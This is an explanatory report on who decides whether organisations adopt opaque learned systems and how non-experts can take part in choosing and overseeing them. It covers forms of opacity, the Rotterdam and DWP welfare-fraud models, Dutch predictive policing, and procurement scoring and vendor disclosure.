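# Who decides on adopting opaque AI systems, and how non-experts can take part in choosing and overseeing them

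## What opacity is, and what adopting and overseeing a system involve

Hospitals, employers, welfare offices and courts increasingly rely on software whose behaviour comes from training on past data. A training algorithm finds numerical weights or branching questions that fit the data, so nobody writes the rules by hand. The result is often an opaque learned system, one too large or too tangled for anyone to explain fully by looking inside. An adoption decision is an organisation's choice about whether to build, buy, pilot, extend or abandon such a system, or do without one. An organisation that goes ahead also needs oversight, which means monitoring the system in use with some power to correct, limit or stop it.

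Technical specialists build, test and evaluate these systems, either inside the organisation or at a vendor. Most of the people who use the systems, or whose benefits, shifts or treatment depend on them, have no training in machine learning. How they can take part depends on why they cannot see how the system works and on which decisions about it are open to them.

### A written rule and a trained score

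Dutch welfare offices have looked for benefit fraud with both software written by people and software that learned from data. For two decades, more than a hundred municipalities used the *fraudescorekaart*, a spreadsheet and script that calculated a risk score by weighting facts about a person, such as driving a taxi, level of education or living in a low-income neighbourhood. Reporters obtained the file for Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* and rebuilt the calculation as an interactive page where anyone can enter details and watch the score change. A clerk can trace a claimant's high score to particular entries.

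In 2017 Rotterdam, with help from the consultancy Accenture, used a training algorithm to derive scoring rules from data, rather than having people set weights for things like being a taxi driver. The city supplied records of people it had already investigated, each labelled fraud or no fraud, with 315 facts about each person. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and found that the algorithm had built 500 decision trees from these records. Each tree is a chain of up to nine questions (such as whether the person is female) that ends in a number. Each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones, and the program combines the numbers into a score between 0 and 1. Every question is readable, but one person's score can depend on the answers to as many as 4,500 of them, and no line of the program gives the reason for the score.

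A legible system is not necessarily a good one. Nobody outside had ever validated the scorecard's weights, and indicators such as "risk neighbourhood" rested on subjective judgement. Rotterdam did test its trained score, and found it only 50 per cent better at finding fraud than picking people at random. Learned systems also vary in how opaque they are. Amsterdam later chose an Explainable Boosting Machine for its own welfare model. Lighthouse Reports noted that the model used 15 features and belongs to a family designed for explainability. Large language models, with billions of weights, are far more opaque.

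### Three forms of opacity

Much of the later writing on opacity starts from Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), which separates three forms of opacity that people tend to confuse when they call a system a black box: deliberate secrecy by a company or a state, the observer's lack of technical knowledge, and the complexity that comes from machine learning itself and the scale at which it works. Burrell argues that the remedy depends on the form of opacity.

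Organisations usually justify secrecy by saying that the method is a valuable trade secret or that people would game the system if they knew how it worked (John Danaher, *What's happening inside the black box?*, Philosophical Disquisitions, 2016). The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a model that flags possible fraud in requests for benefit advances, but its official public record, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (December 2025), lists the model's architecture, training data and even its name as "withheld". Disclosure removes this kind of opacity. Where full publication would do harm, Danaher suggested having auditors inspect the system on the public's behalf. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) places COMPAS in this category, a proprietary tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court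 upheld its use without being able to verify the method, but Rost judged that any reviewer with statistical training could assess the tool if its owner opened it to inspection.

The words "with statistical training" matter because most people still face Burrell's second form of opacity after a system is disclosed. Publishing source code helps only people who can read code. When Rotterdam handed over its model and performance reports, the journalists asked outside experts to interpret the curve that plots correct flags against false ones. One of these experts, the AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, called the result "essentially random guessing". Non-experts can overcome this form of opacity through education or with help from someone who can explain the material, such as a specialist journalist or an adviser they choose themselves.

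Complexity can make an AI system opaque even to experts with full access to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the builders of neural networks specify how the models learn but not what they learn, and that methods for examining the inside have lagged behind the models' abilities. The builders don't fully understand the learning process either. Training starts from an initial set of weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce error on the examples. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) argues that small differences in the starting weights, feedback from one adjustment to the next, and the particular training data can each change the course of learning in ways that even designers with full access struggle to understand. Some of this opacity may be irreducible, because networks could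 not learn as they do without these properties. This is a philosophical argument, based on an analogy with complex systems in nature.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, went further and proved a limit. A system that works in a complex environment and performs well cannot have an explanation that is both readable and completely faithful to everything it does. They used length as the test of readability, because nobody can take in an explanation of unlimited size. Leaving out small terms, and averaging over cases, their inequality is:

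log-perplexity of the system + length of a faithful explanation ≥ complexity of the correct outputs

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts. Complexity here means the length of the shortest program that would produce the right output from the input. If the complexity is large, either the system is poor or its full explanation is too long to read. The theorem still allows short explanations of part of a system's behaviour, and Suzuki and Wang advise regulators to plan for these. It also constrains systems little where the correct outputs are simple. An organisation with a modest prediction task can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a simpler model, which was Danaher's remedy for the third form.

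When a vendor says nobody can explain its product, it is worth finding out which form of opacity the vendor means. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) classes secrecy, poor documentation and bad interface design as "accidental" opacity, which is avoidable; only the remaining opacity comes from the technology itself.

### The decisions, in order

Adopting and overseeing a system involves at least seven decisions: choosing the problem, choosing the target and the measure of success, selecting a product, piloting it, approving it, monitoring it, and renewing or withdrawing it. The Rotterdam and DWP cases show what most of these decisions entail.

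The first decision is which problem to solve, and it often goes unnoticed. The DWP set out to reduce fraud in advances, the loans that support new claimants until their first payment. Claimants might have named slow payment as the problem if anyone had asked them. An organisation can also decide most easily at this stage that it doesn't need a learned system. Before the DWP used a model, it required all claimants to attend a face-to-face appointment to get an advance.

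Someone must next choose the target, which is what the system learns to predict. Rotterdam's label of "fraud" covered both deliberate and accidental breaches, so the training algorithm picked up patterns common among people who filled in forms carelessly as well as among people who cheated. Someone also has to choose the measure of success. The DWP reports that its model is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random sample. Such a figure measures how often investigations find fraud, but not the burden they place on honest claimants. Whether to include that burden is a question of values.

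To select a product, an organisation chooses whether to build, commission or buy it. Rotterdam worked with a consultancy, while the DWP lists no third party. The organisation then pilots the system on a limited scale, or alongside the existing process, before people depend on it.

Approving a system includes deciding how the organisation will use its output. One decision is where to set the threshold, the score above which the system flags a case. The threshold determines the balance between missed cases and false alarms. Rotterdam set it to flag the top 10 per cent of scores. Another decision is who acts on a flag. At the DWP, an employee reviews each flagged request and decides on it. To guard against bias, the department mixes in control cases and does not tell the employee that a referral came from the model.

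Monitoring can be planned but not carried out. Rotterdam's code included a script to check whether people of a given gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the high scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used it. The DWP regularly assesses its model for fairness and retrains it if performance drops significantly or an assessment finds statistical disparities. Retraining reopens earlier decisions because fresh data can change whom the system flags, so in practice the decisions don't strictly follow the order in which they are listed.

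The last step is deciding whether to keep using the system. In Rotterdam and at DWP, the body that ran the system also assessed it and made this decision. Rotterdam suspended its system in 2021 after internal assessments found bias that the city could not remove. DWP considered its statistical results for 2024 to 2025, the scale of fraud, the safeguards and the effect on claimants, and concluded that continued use was "reasonable and proportionate".

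### Who counts as a non-expert

In this report, a non-expert is a person without technical training in machine learning, but expertise is relative to a subject. A nurse without that training is still an expert on the ward, who knows which alarms staff ignore at night, which readings they enter late, and which patients never complain. The engineer who built the alarm system lacks that expertise. Opacity is also relative. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adopts the definition of an opaque system as one "not known in further detail", so opacity depends on what somebody knows as well as on the machine.

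An older case from city planning shows how this other expertise can reveal that professionals have chosen the wrong problem, even when they have made no technical error. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) reports that professional planners in 1960s Denver saw shopkeepers in a poor neighbourhood overcharging and concluded that residents "badly needed consumer education". The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and advice and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. Planners and residents then agreed to drop the education programme and create credit institutions.

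Non-experts include frontline workers, affected people and the general public, who differ in what they know and what they have at stake. Frontline workers know how the work is done in practice and how the data are produced. Rotterdam's model, for example, used caseworkers' subjective assessments, including comments on people's appearance, and a caseworker would know how much thought went into such comments. Workers could lose their jobs or their discretion, or be blamed when something goes wrong. Affected people, those the system helps make decisions about, know what happens after someone is flagged. For some in Rotterdam, it was a home visit in which investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. They may stand to lose their entire income. The general public has no particular knowledge of either kind, but it pays for public systems, lives with the precedents they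 set, and can weigh fraud against intrusion without a personal interest in the case.

These interests can conflict. A tool may reduce a caseworker's workload by making errors that harm claimants, and a union representative on a committee does not represent claimants, so it matters who chooses the participants. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) examined 80 research projects that described their methods as participatory and found that in 74 of them the project leads had identified and chosen most of the people involved.

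### Degrees of participation

Most later scales of participation derive from Arnstein's article. Writing about American anti-poverty and urban renewal programmes, she arranged eight kinds of participation as rungs of a ladder, according to how much power citizens had over the outcome. On the two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials "educate" or "cure" the participants. The next three are informing, consultation and placation. She called these tokenism because citizens may hear and speak but have no assurance that anyone will act on their views. Citizens gain power on the top three rungs. They can negotiate in partnership, and their power increases through delegated power to citizen control, where they hold most of the decision-making seats or manage the programme outright.

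One of her examples, which doesn't involve a computer, is a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, where residents discussed a plan for six playgrounds for small children. The neighbourhood was half black and half white, but the plan put four of the six playgrounds in the white part. When black representatives objected, an official replied with a long technical account of costs per square foot. Most residents did not follow it, and they endorsed the plan, although federal observers could see fairer options within the same budget.

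For learned systems, a shorter scale of five levels is enough. People may be informed of a decision, or consulted by a body that keeps the power to decide. Under co-decision, a decision takes effect only if the people represented, or an arbiter who settles the dispute, agree to it. A veto lets them block a proposal permanently but not replace it with another. With control, they make the decision themselves. Co-decision is close to partnership on Arnstein's ladder, which has no separate rung for a veto.

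She warned that the ladder is a simplification, that reality might have 150 rungs, and that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc. The top rung is also not always the right one. Delgado and colleagues, whose own scale runs from consulting people to letting them own the project, do not treat ownership as the proper goal for every case. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) want far more public power over AI, but in *The Right to AI* they accept that the need for technical oversight or legal accountability may constrain participation in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice.

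The degree of participation also depends on the decision, since the same people may have a strong say over one and none over another. All 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues examined let participants shape the user interface. Eight let them influence the type of model, its inputs, its objective or its thresholds. None let them rule out AI, partly because the sample contained only projects defined as AI projects from the start. Yet whether to use AI is the first decision, and the others depend on it.

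### Two reasons for taking part

Delgado and colleagues divide the arguments for participation into instrumental and normative ones. The instrumental argument is that decisions are better when people with other knowledge help make them, as in Denver. But "better" can mean that decisions are closer to people's needs, or that they bring the designers more profit or legitimacy. The normative argument is that people have a right to a say in what governs them. Mushkani and colleagues base it on democratic theory. They argue that systems that affect access to loans or university places exercise a kind of power over the public, and that people subject to such power should help direct it.

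Many advocates hold both views, but the two call for different evidence and sometimes for different people. If a hospital only wants fewer missed diagnoses, it would invite the nurses who know where the data go wrong, and could stop inviting them if the error rate did not fall. But a hospital that accepts its patients' right to a say would have to invite patients too, and keep inviting them even if their advice did not change the error rate.

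## How opacity moves the decision to technical specialists

Managers, directors or elected officials usually have the formal power to adopt a machine-learning system. But first, someone has to turn their aim into something a computer can predict, choose a measure of success, test the system and explain the results. If the system followed written rules, a manager who doubted the specialists' account could read the rules or ask a colleague to. If the system is opaque, the manager has only the test results and other people's account of them. The people who design and run the tests therefore shape the decision.

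Most of the evidence comes from interviews and fieldwork in public bodies. For *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people at three American agencies: six agency leaders, six research and development staff, two frontline leaders and two frontline workers. They had approached 19 agencies, and contacts at the three that agreed chose the interviewees, so the sample may lean towards agencies comfortable with scrutiny. For *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions*, Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 developers, managers and advisers who had worked on Dutch public-sector systems, ten of them in social security.

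### From a goal to a recommendation

A child protection agency may want to find children in danger. A training algorithm can't learn to do that directly, because it needs past cases with recorded outcomes. So a specialist looks for a recorded event that can stand in for danger, such as a court later removing the child from home. If families the agency already watches closely are more likely to lose their children, the model partly learns to predict the agency's own attention.

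*How AI Developers Overcome Communication Challenges in a Multidisciplinary Team*, a 2021 case study, describes this translation into data-science terms as the AI team's job. The people who know the field explain the problem, give guidance and verify the finished model. At the American agencies, frontline workers had no say in what the model should predict or in the policy on whether they could depart from its advice. One research worker there had objected for years that colleagues built tools around outcomes the agency cared about, such as federal targets, rather than outcomes that mattered to families, and said colleagues were tired of hearing it.

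A caseworker needs very little technical knowledge to object at this stage. Someone has to tell her in plain language what the system will predict and which records will stand in for that outcome. This has to happen before training starts, because changing the target requires training a new model.

Developers do not always seek this role. Dankloff and colleagues found that they often advised on the subject matter as well as building the system, for instance by deciding which facts about a person should count as predictors of fraud. Some lacked both the expertise for this and guidance from people who had it. One interviewee complained of struggling to get a focused answer about how social workers would use the model. Developers can also change their minds about whose knowledge counts. Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2021), in *When the Machine Meets the Expert*, observed the developers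 of a hiring system alternate between excluding and including the knowledge of experts in the field.

The next choice is how to measure success. Suppose the child protection agency receives 1,000 reports, 50 of which concern a child in serious danger. A model flags 100 reports, including 30 of those 50. It misses the other 20 children, and investigators visit 70 families whose children are not in serious danger. Because the model classifies 910 of the 1,000 reports correctly, a specialist can truthfully call it 91 per cent accurate, although a program that flagged no reports would be 95 per cent accurate.

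A non-expert can question the counts much more easily than the percentage. She also needs the same counts for staff's current decisions, because missing 20 children is worse only if staff now miss fewer. Managers often leave such matters to others. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), nine of 26 practitioners said that technical staff and experts in the field interpreted fairness requirements. Only four mentioned supervisors, project managers or government authorities guiding or approving such decisions.

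Someone then has to test the opaque model, mainly by running it on cases with known outcomes and counting the errors. The team that built the system often has the model, records and statistical knowledge this requires. The American agencies did involve other staff, but only in narrow ways. They asked some frontline leaders whether the variables with the most weight in a model "made sense", and some frontline workers to try out a nearly finished tool. One of these workers said that colleagues ran the tool without evaluating it. They may have been afraid of insulting the developers, short of time, or unsure what feedback the developers wanted. To dispute a test's results, such workers would need time away from their caseload, the freedom to try cases they chose themselves, and someone other than the builder to report to.

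Finally, someone explains the results to the people who will decide. Dankloff and colleagues found that policy-makers and users often could not interpret a system's limitations and uncertainty, and relied on developers to make decisions about fairness. By this point, a director may be deciding only whether to deploy a particular model at a particular threshold. Earlier choices have ruled out other options, which might have included a different target or two more caseworkers. To reopen those choices, the director would need a list of what the team rejected and why, with "no system" among the options, and an independent person to ask about it. Affected people rarely take part. Citizens were absent from every phase of the Dutch projects, though one of the American agencies took advice on ethics from an outside committee that included parent advocates and people who had been in foster care.

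### Interpreters at a Dutch police station

*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2021) gives the fullest account of what happens when someone has to explain an opaque system to managers. It is based on 31 months of fieldwork with the Dutch police, whose data scientists had built the Crime Anticipation System. The system divides the country into small squares and predicts where and when burglaries, car thefts and similar crimes are likely. It uses 47 variables, including recent burglaries and average house prices, and shows its predictions as coloured squares on a map.

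Police managers did not want to work with the map, and intelligence officers ended up explaining it. These officers were a low-status back-office group who had until then searched databases on request. One researcher spent 565 hours observing them at a station in a large city, and the team held 33 formal interviews with officers, data scientists and managers.

At first the intelligence officers copied every prediction into a document, which took 168 selections from a drop-down menu each week. Managers ignored the lists because they were long and included no reasons. The officers then asked the data scientists why a given square turned red. They received a list of the model's variables, but it didn't show which ones had mattered for that square.

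So the officers searched the police records for reasons themselves. They noticed that the system often predicted burglaries in the morning. People who had been out all day would report a break-in as happening between, say, 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., and the officers worked out that the system used only the start time. They suggested another way of calculating times, but the data scientists replied that theirs was the only scientifically proven method. When an officer pointed out that the system was predicting car burglaries in a place where cars were not allowed, a data scientist insisted that it was a parking area. The officers, who had no training in machine learning, had raised specific objections that anyone could check, but none of them led to a change in the model.

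But the officers gained a great deal of influence over the managers. They cut the average number of time slots they reported from 28 to five and the number of locations from 56 to two, dropped predictions that made no sense to them, and added likely explanations and suspects. Managers liked this and gave the officers about 20 minutes at the start of regular management meetings. When burglaries fell by 47 per cent in a year, managers gave the learning algorithm much of the credit, although the fall could have had other causes. Eventually the officers stopped using the system and asked the local IT desk for a simple Excel-based tool whose calculations they could check. They gave managers a single slide of advice without saying where it came from. Managers usually followed the advice and never learned that the officers had replaced the predictions.

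Managers who could not follow the system had come to depend on the people who explained it, as one would expect if opacity moves decisions. But these explainers were not machine-learning specialists, and they won the managers' trust through what they learned about police work. Part of the opacity was also avoidable. The system used logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted variables, and a developer can usually list the variables that raised a particular score most. One officer said that even the top three would have been something. A better explanation still might not have reached the managers, who were often looking at their phones while the officers presented.

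*Navigating Power Dynamics in the Public Sector through AI-driven Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Mahroof, Weerakkody and colleagues, 2025) describes a related shift in a large public institution, based on interviews with 30 operational managers and analysts. "Hybrid" analysts, in-house staff who had technical skills and knew the institution well, were gaining influence there. Their rise caused tension with managers and with the analysts who served the whole organisation, and the researchers recommend building up other people's skills so that institutions rely on hybrid analysts less. This is one institution, and such analysts might well gain influence with any complicated software. Still, the Dutch officers and the hybrid analysts shared the advantage of being able to speak to both sides. A non-expert who wants to contest a system needs help from someone with that ability, preferably someone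 who doesn't work for the system's sponsor.

### What happens to objections

Frontline staff at the American agencies objected, and leaders and developers heard them. What happened next depended largely on why the leaders thought staff objected. Many described trying to "convince" staff of the value of AI tools and were frustrated by how little effect this had. They believed that staff feared for their jobs, saw algorithms as mysterious because of the media, or did not understand how the agency would use the tool. One developer hoped to change minds by measuring the accuracy and fairness of human decisions, to show staff that their own way of deciding was "an algorithm in and of itself".

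The frontline workers who spoke to Kawakami and colleagues had other worries. A model's quality depends on its data, and they would have to enter that data consistently, on top of the rest of their work. One was tired of hearing that the tool only required pushing a button, and said that people who said this did not understand the job. The worry about extra work was realistic, as another agency's experience shows. A researcher there had warned that a new tool would create more data entry, and staff proposed a system that would fill in the fields automatically. The development team couldn't build it because they did not control the data-entry software.

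Training in machine learning would not help people who are worried about data entry. It is hard to say how common such misreadings are, because the study included only four frontline staff, all from one agency and all suggested by the agency's contact.

Technical standing also affects whose objections count. The research worker who had complained about the agency's targets expected some colleagues not to take feedback from "non-technical" people seriously, and had often seen well-meaning analysts fail to hear or understand what local residents told them. An agency leader had watched people with no technical background sit through meetings with no idea what the others were discussing. Some people also silence themselves because they doubt their own judgment. In *Power and Play* (2024), a study of how teams discuss AI ethics, a woman without an engineering background said that when an engineer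 with two decades at the company seemed wrong to her, she wondered whether she was the one who was mistaken.

Occupations that already have little standing may fare worst. *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work* (Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reviews what researchers and others have written about AI in American social work, home health care and school teaching. Women do most of this work, and its pay and status are low for the education it requires. The review describes a loop in which developers and managers underestimate what the workers know, so they leave the workers out of the design, build the tool around managers' goals and judge it by measures that suit the software. Workers often cannot refuse to use the tool. When it performs poorly, they get the blame, which seems to confirm that they lacked skill.

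Each occupation shows a different part of the loop. In social work, developers misunderstood how staff screen reports of child maltreatment, so they evaluated tools against goals the staff did not have. Leaders of health organisations did not see home health aides as an integral part of the system, so they designed for higher-status professionals. Teachers had no part in choosing their schools' technology, so developers had little reason to learn how teachers work. When the technology failed, school districts and developers often blamed it on teachers' incompetence.

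The loop is a plausible but untested reading of earlier studies and the team's own years of fieldwork. The researchers chose three occupations they knew and did not compare them with better-regarded ones such as surgery. In a May 2026 summary on the Big Data & Society journal's blog, they went further and argued that in many workplaces AI failure is a more immediate issue than job losses.

### Other causes of the same shift

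The failure-loops paper also contains a reason to doubt that opacity is the main cause. It cites Forsythe's 1993 research on expert systems, an older kind of AI in which developers interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as rules. Those developers also overlooked the specialists' social and maintenance work, even though anyone with patience could have read the rules they wrote.

People with authority can overrule those with technical knowledge, even without understanding the model. One of the American agencies built a tool to score the risk of child maltreatment but never used it because a director was opposed. The director, who belonged to a minority and had been a teenage parent, wondered what the tool would have done to their own family when child services called them in. The manager of the development team thought it would have rated the family as very low risk.

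Newsrooms are another counterexample. In the interviews for *It Might be Technically Impressive, But It's Practically Useless to us* (2024), journalists dominated decisions about AI, and technologists said that others had made the key choices before involving them. Caseworkers elsewhere make almost the same complaint about developers. Editorial authority is well established in newspapers, while technologists tend to be newcomers still learning journalism.

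Money and pressure from above often determine whether an organisation wants a system. American social work agencies have turned to risk tools because they are short of staff. According to research cited by Dankloff and colleagues, Dutch municipalities invested in data when central government gave them more tasks without more resources. *Making Sense of AI Limitations* (Übellacker, 2025) gathers studies in which senior managers' support, competition and government policy drive adoption. Übellacker's own evidence is limited to seven interviews for a master's thesis, but the pressures are familiar from other technologies.

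Lawyers also influence these decisions. Attorneys advised some leaders and developers at the American agencies against building new decision tools, because the scores might be used against the agency in a lawsuit. A frontline worker who had piloted a tool for deciding when children could go home feared that a parent's attorney would cite a favourable score in court even though staff knew of violence in the home. One agency leader avoided lawyers, believing they considered only the risks. Where a vendor keeps its method secret, even an agency's own specialists may be unable to investigate a problem.

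*Last Place in the AI-First Economy* (2026), from the research institute Data & Society, gives the broadest rival explanation. It argues that power, control and ideology shape the adoption of AI at work, and that policy that secures benefits for workers achieves more than including their perspectives in design. If so, employers might still impose a system that they could explain perfectly.

Many managers cannot follow the tools either. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about algorithmic management, software that does all or part of a manager's job, such as setting shifts or rating performance. Of those whose firms used it, 27 per cent said they could not follow the logic of its decisions or recommendations, and 28 per cent said it was unclear who was accountable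 when these were wrong, according to *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, the OECD's summary of the results published in 2025.

These figures fit the idea that people can have formal authority over a tool without understanding it, but they don't prove that learned models are the cause. The tools in the survey didn't have to use AI, so some managers may have been confused by ordinary rules that nobody had shown them. Sixty per cent of the managers thought the tools improved their decisions, partly because they felt they had more autonomy. But they were describing their daily decisions with a tool, and a manager can feel freer in those while having had little say in which tool the firm bought.

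None of this research compares opaque and legible systems in otherwise similar organisations, so nobody can say how much of the shift opacity causes. Opacity probably most affects people who want to change a system rather than stop it. The director in the child maltreatment case needed only authority to reject the system. But someone who wants a different threshold, or who would approve the system only if its errors fall evenly, has to show how the model behaves, which for an opaque model requires access to the tests.

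### Chatbots and informal use

The sequence from target to recommendation applies when an organisation adopts a system through a project, but a worker can start using a chatbot in minutes, without a data scientist or a purchase order. In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish an organisation's choice to buy and deploy a tool from an individual's choice to keep consulting it. Their 16 interviews covered medicine, law, journalism and the public sector in the United States. A clinician described colleagues trying out a secure language model that their institution had opened to the whole hospital. Someone in the legal field said it had become a little shameful to use ChatGPT for legal work. Several interviewees liked being able to ask chatbots follow-up questions, as they would with a colleague.

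Non-experts gain some control when each can decide whether the tool is useful and stop using it if it isn't. But it is much harder for one person to judge the tool's overall reliability. A lawyer who checks one draft for invented cases can't tell how often the same model invents them across thousands of drafts, or whether last month's update made it worse. Answering those questions takes systematic testing, so use can spread through an organisation while only a few specialists and the vendor are able to evaluate the tool. Sometimes workers use AI without knowing it. Staff at one city agency said that vendors added AI features to existing software through routine updates without telling them, and the city had begun documenting where its departments used AI.

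### The case for deferring to specialists

There is a good argument that none of this is a problem. People cross bridges without checking the engineering and take medicines whose chemistry they could not explain. They would be worse off if they insisted on following every step, and letting them vote on a bridge's steel would not make it safer. Adopting a learned system is also largely a technical matter, and people who don't understand the technology can choose badly. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) warns that non-technical staff may ban a system that developers could have fixed, or recommend one whose risks they do not fully understand. The director's veto may have been an example. If the development manager was right about the score, a mistaken guess about the model kept a tool from families like the director's own.

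People defer to doctors and engineers for more than their knowledge, however. A surgeon can lose their licence, must meet standards set by other surgeons, and may have to pay for negligence. Surgical procedures usually have a record of results in many patients. Developers of learned systems generally need no licence, and a new model trained for one agency has no record there. A city official told Kawakami and colleagues that AI guidelines called for algorithm auditors, a job that many cities do not have, to apply standards that did not yet exist. A participant at the same agency wanted vendors to share liability in lawsuits over their tools so that they would have a reason to take more care.

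People can also question a human expert. A defence attorney whom Yu and colleagues interviewed recalled that probation officers and other experts used to explain why they thought someone was likely to reoffend, whereas the court now gets a score. The attorney would have the right to cross-examine an expert witness but has no comparable way to challenge the score. Someone who defers to a doctor can likewise ask for reasons, notice hesitation or get a second opinion. A chatbot will answer questions about its advice, but even a fluent answer may not describe how the model arrived at that advice.

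These differences could shrink if governments licensed auditors, assigned liability and required local trials. A system with years of good results on local cases might then deserve more trust than an overworked official's hunch, and deference on matters of fact would be much easier to defend.

It would still not cover the value judgments hidden in technical settings. In the example of the agency with 1,000 reports, the model found 30 of the 50 children in danger and sent investigators to 70 families needlessly. A lower threshold might find 40 of the children but send investigators to 200 families needlessly. A specialist is the right person to work out those numbers, but statistical training cannot settle whether finding ten more children justifies 130 more needless investigations. A developer who sets the threshold decides that question for everyone. In medicine, the surgeon explains the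 odds and the patient decides whether to have the operation. An agency could similarly have specialists set out the results at several thresholds and leave the choice to people accountable for it, with caseworkers and families taking part.

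## Purchasing rules and contracts

An agency can show caseworkers and families several possible thresholds only if it has the system's test results. Most public bodies buy their systems, and the vendor usually holds those results. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees who work on technology purchasing or governance in seven American cities. Five of the cities could not build AI systems themselves and bought them under the same rules, some decades old, that they use for pencils and school buses. Those rules determine who sees a proposal, who can stop it and what the vendor has to promise.

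The researchers reached the cities through professional contacts, and the sample leans towards large cities and technology staff. They did not interview vendors or residents. Most research on buying AI is about government. Private companies can follow the same steps but are usually not required to.

### From request to renewal

Suppose a city's housing office wants software that ranks tenants' repair requests by urgency. The head of the office starts the purchasing process by requesting it. Repair coordinators and tenants may know that the real problem is a lack of plumbers, but the head of the office doesn't normally have to consult them.

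The city's IT staff may then review the request. Some of the cities required this review before any purchase, but in another, departments such as the police could buy technology without consulting IT. Three cities had added a separate AI review to look for possible harms, although in many places a risk assessment had no immediate consequence.

Next, the housing office and a procurement specialist write a request for proposals, which tells vendors what the city needs and how it will judge their bids. The usual criteria for software include security, ease of use and compatibility with existing systems. They seldom cover how often the software is wrong, because buyers assume ordinary software does what its programmers intended. A repair coordinator could add a test a technical reviewer might not think of, such as whether the system recognises a gas leak when the tenant mentions only a funny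 smell.

A panel of employees scores the bids. In one city, ten people gave each bid between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to choose three vendors for a live demonstration. Vendors run these demonstrations, so they can pick examples that work. If the city tried the systems on its own past requests, coordinators could include difficult cases.

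Agencies can test AI systems before buying them. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covers 13 federal AI purchases. One was Maven, a military programme that searches aerial and satellite images for potential targets. Its officials gave several vendors small contracts and tested their systems before committing to larger contracts. But the cities had to sign a contract before they could use a system that the vendor kept behind a paywall. Once harms appeared, three employees regretted the terms they had negotiated.

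Lawyers for the city and the vendor settle the contract, often starting from one side's template. Some city councils vote on every contract, which gives residents a chance to object in public, but other cities don't require a vote. The office that uses the software typically decides whether to renew the contract when it runs out. Coordinators and tenants could tell that office whether urgent repairs now happen sooner.

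2025 guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) directs federal agencies to assemble a team from several fields when they buy AI. According to GAO, the guidance asks for expertise in areas such as acquisition, cybersecurity, civil rights, budgeting and law, and in others "as necessary". It doesn't specifically name the staff who will use the system or the people whose cases it will sort.

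### Scoring the bids

Putting repair coordinators on the panel may change nothing. Suppose the technical reviewers give product A 9 out of 10 for its test results, but the frontline reviewers give it 4 because correcting a wrong ranking takes six screens. Product B gets 7 from the technical reviewers and 8 from the frontline. The winner depends on how much each group's score counts:

| Technical / frontline weight | Product A | Product B | Winner |
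|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 8.0 | 7.2 | A |
| 70 / 30 | 7.5 | 7.3 | A |
| 60 / 40 | 7.0 | 7.4 | B |

The products tie when frontline scores carry exactly one third of the weight. Below that, A can win even if every frontline reviewer rates it poorly. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides whether frontline reviewers can affect the choice.

If a city never discusses weights and counts every reviewer equally, the makeup of the panel determines how much weight each group has. On a panel of ten in this example, three coordinators would lose to seven technical staff, but four would win against six. Coordinators also lose influence if they mark cautiously. If they felt unsure of themselves among engineers and gave A 5 and B 7, they would need more than half the weight to win. Price can override the two groups' combined scores. If it counts for 30 per cent of the total, and A earns 9 for price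 and B earns 6, A wins by 7.6 to 7.0 even with the remaining weight split 60/40 between the groups.

A minimum score avoids these problems. If the city rejects any product with a frontline score below 5, A is eliminated no matter how much weight that score carries. This gives the frontline reviewers a veto over products they consider unusable. The city could end up with no acceptable bid, so it should announce the minimum in the request for proposals, when vendors can still adapt their products.

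None of this protects the tenants, whose interests can conflict with the coordinators'. Tenants would need their own score, with its own weight or minimum. A confident engineer can also talk a coordinator into changing her score during the panel's discussion. Reviewers can guard against that by recording their scores before they meet.

### What vendors disclose

The panel also needs information from vendors to score. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, publishes a FactSheet with 23 open questions for vendors about their systems. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on 39 completed FactSheets and interviews with 19 vendors and officials. Sixteen of the FactSheets earned the top mark for explaining the product's purpose and the limits on its use, but 22 got the lowest mark for information about training data. Twenty-one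 gave no performance results, including 18 that mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. Another vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" and did not describe the tests.

A repair coordinator can use the sheets to judge whether a product's stated purpose fits her work, but neither she nor a data scientist can judge an accuracy figure without knowing what the vendor tested. Much of this opacity is deliberate. Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they feared competitors would obtain their answers through public-records laws. Some also treated the sheets as advertising, because the coalition publishes them in a searchable registry. Others could not answer because they had built their product on another company's model and did not know what data that model was trained on.

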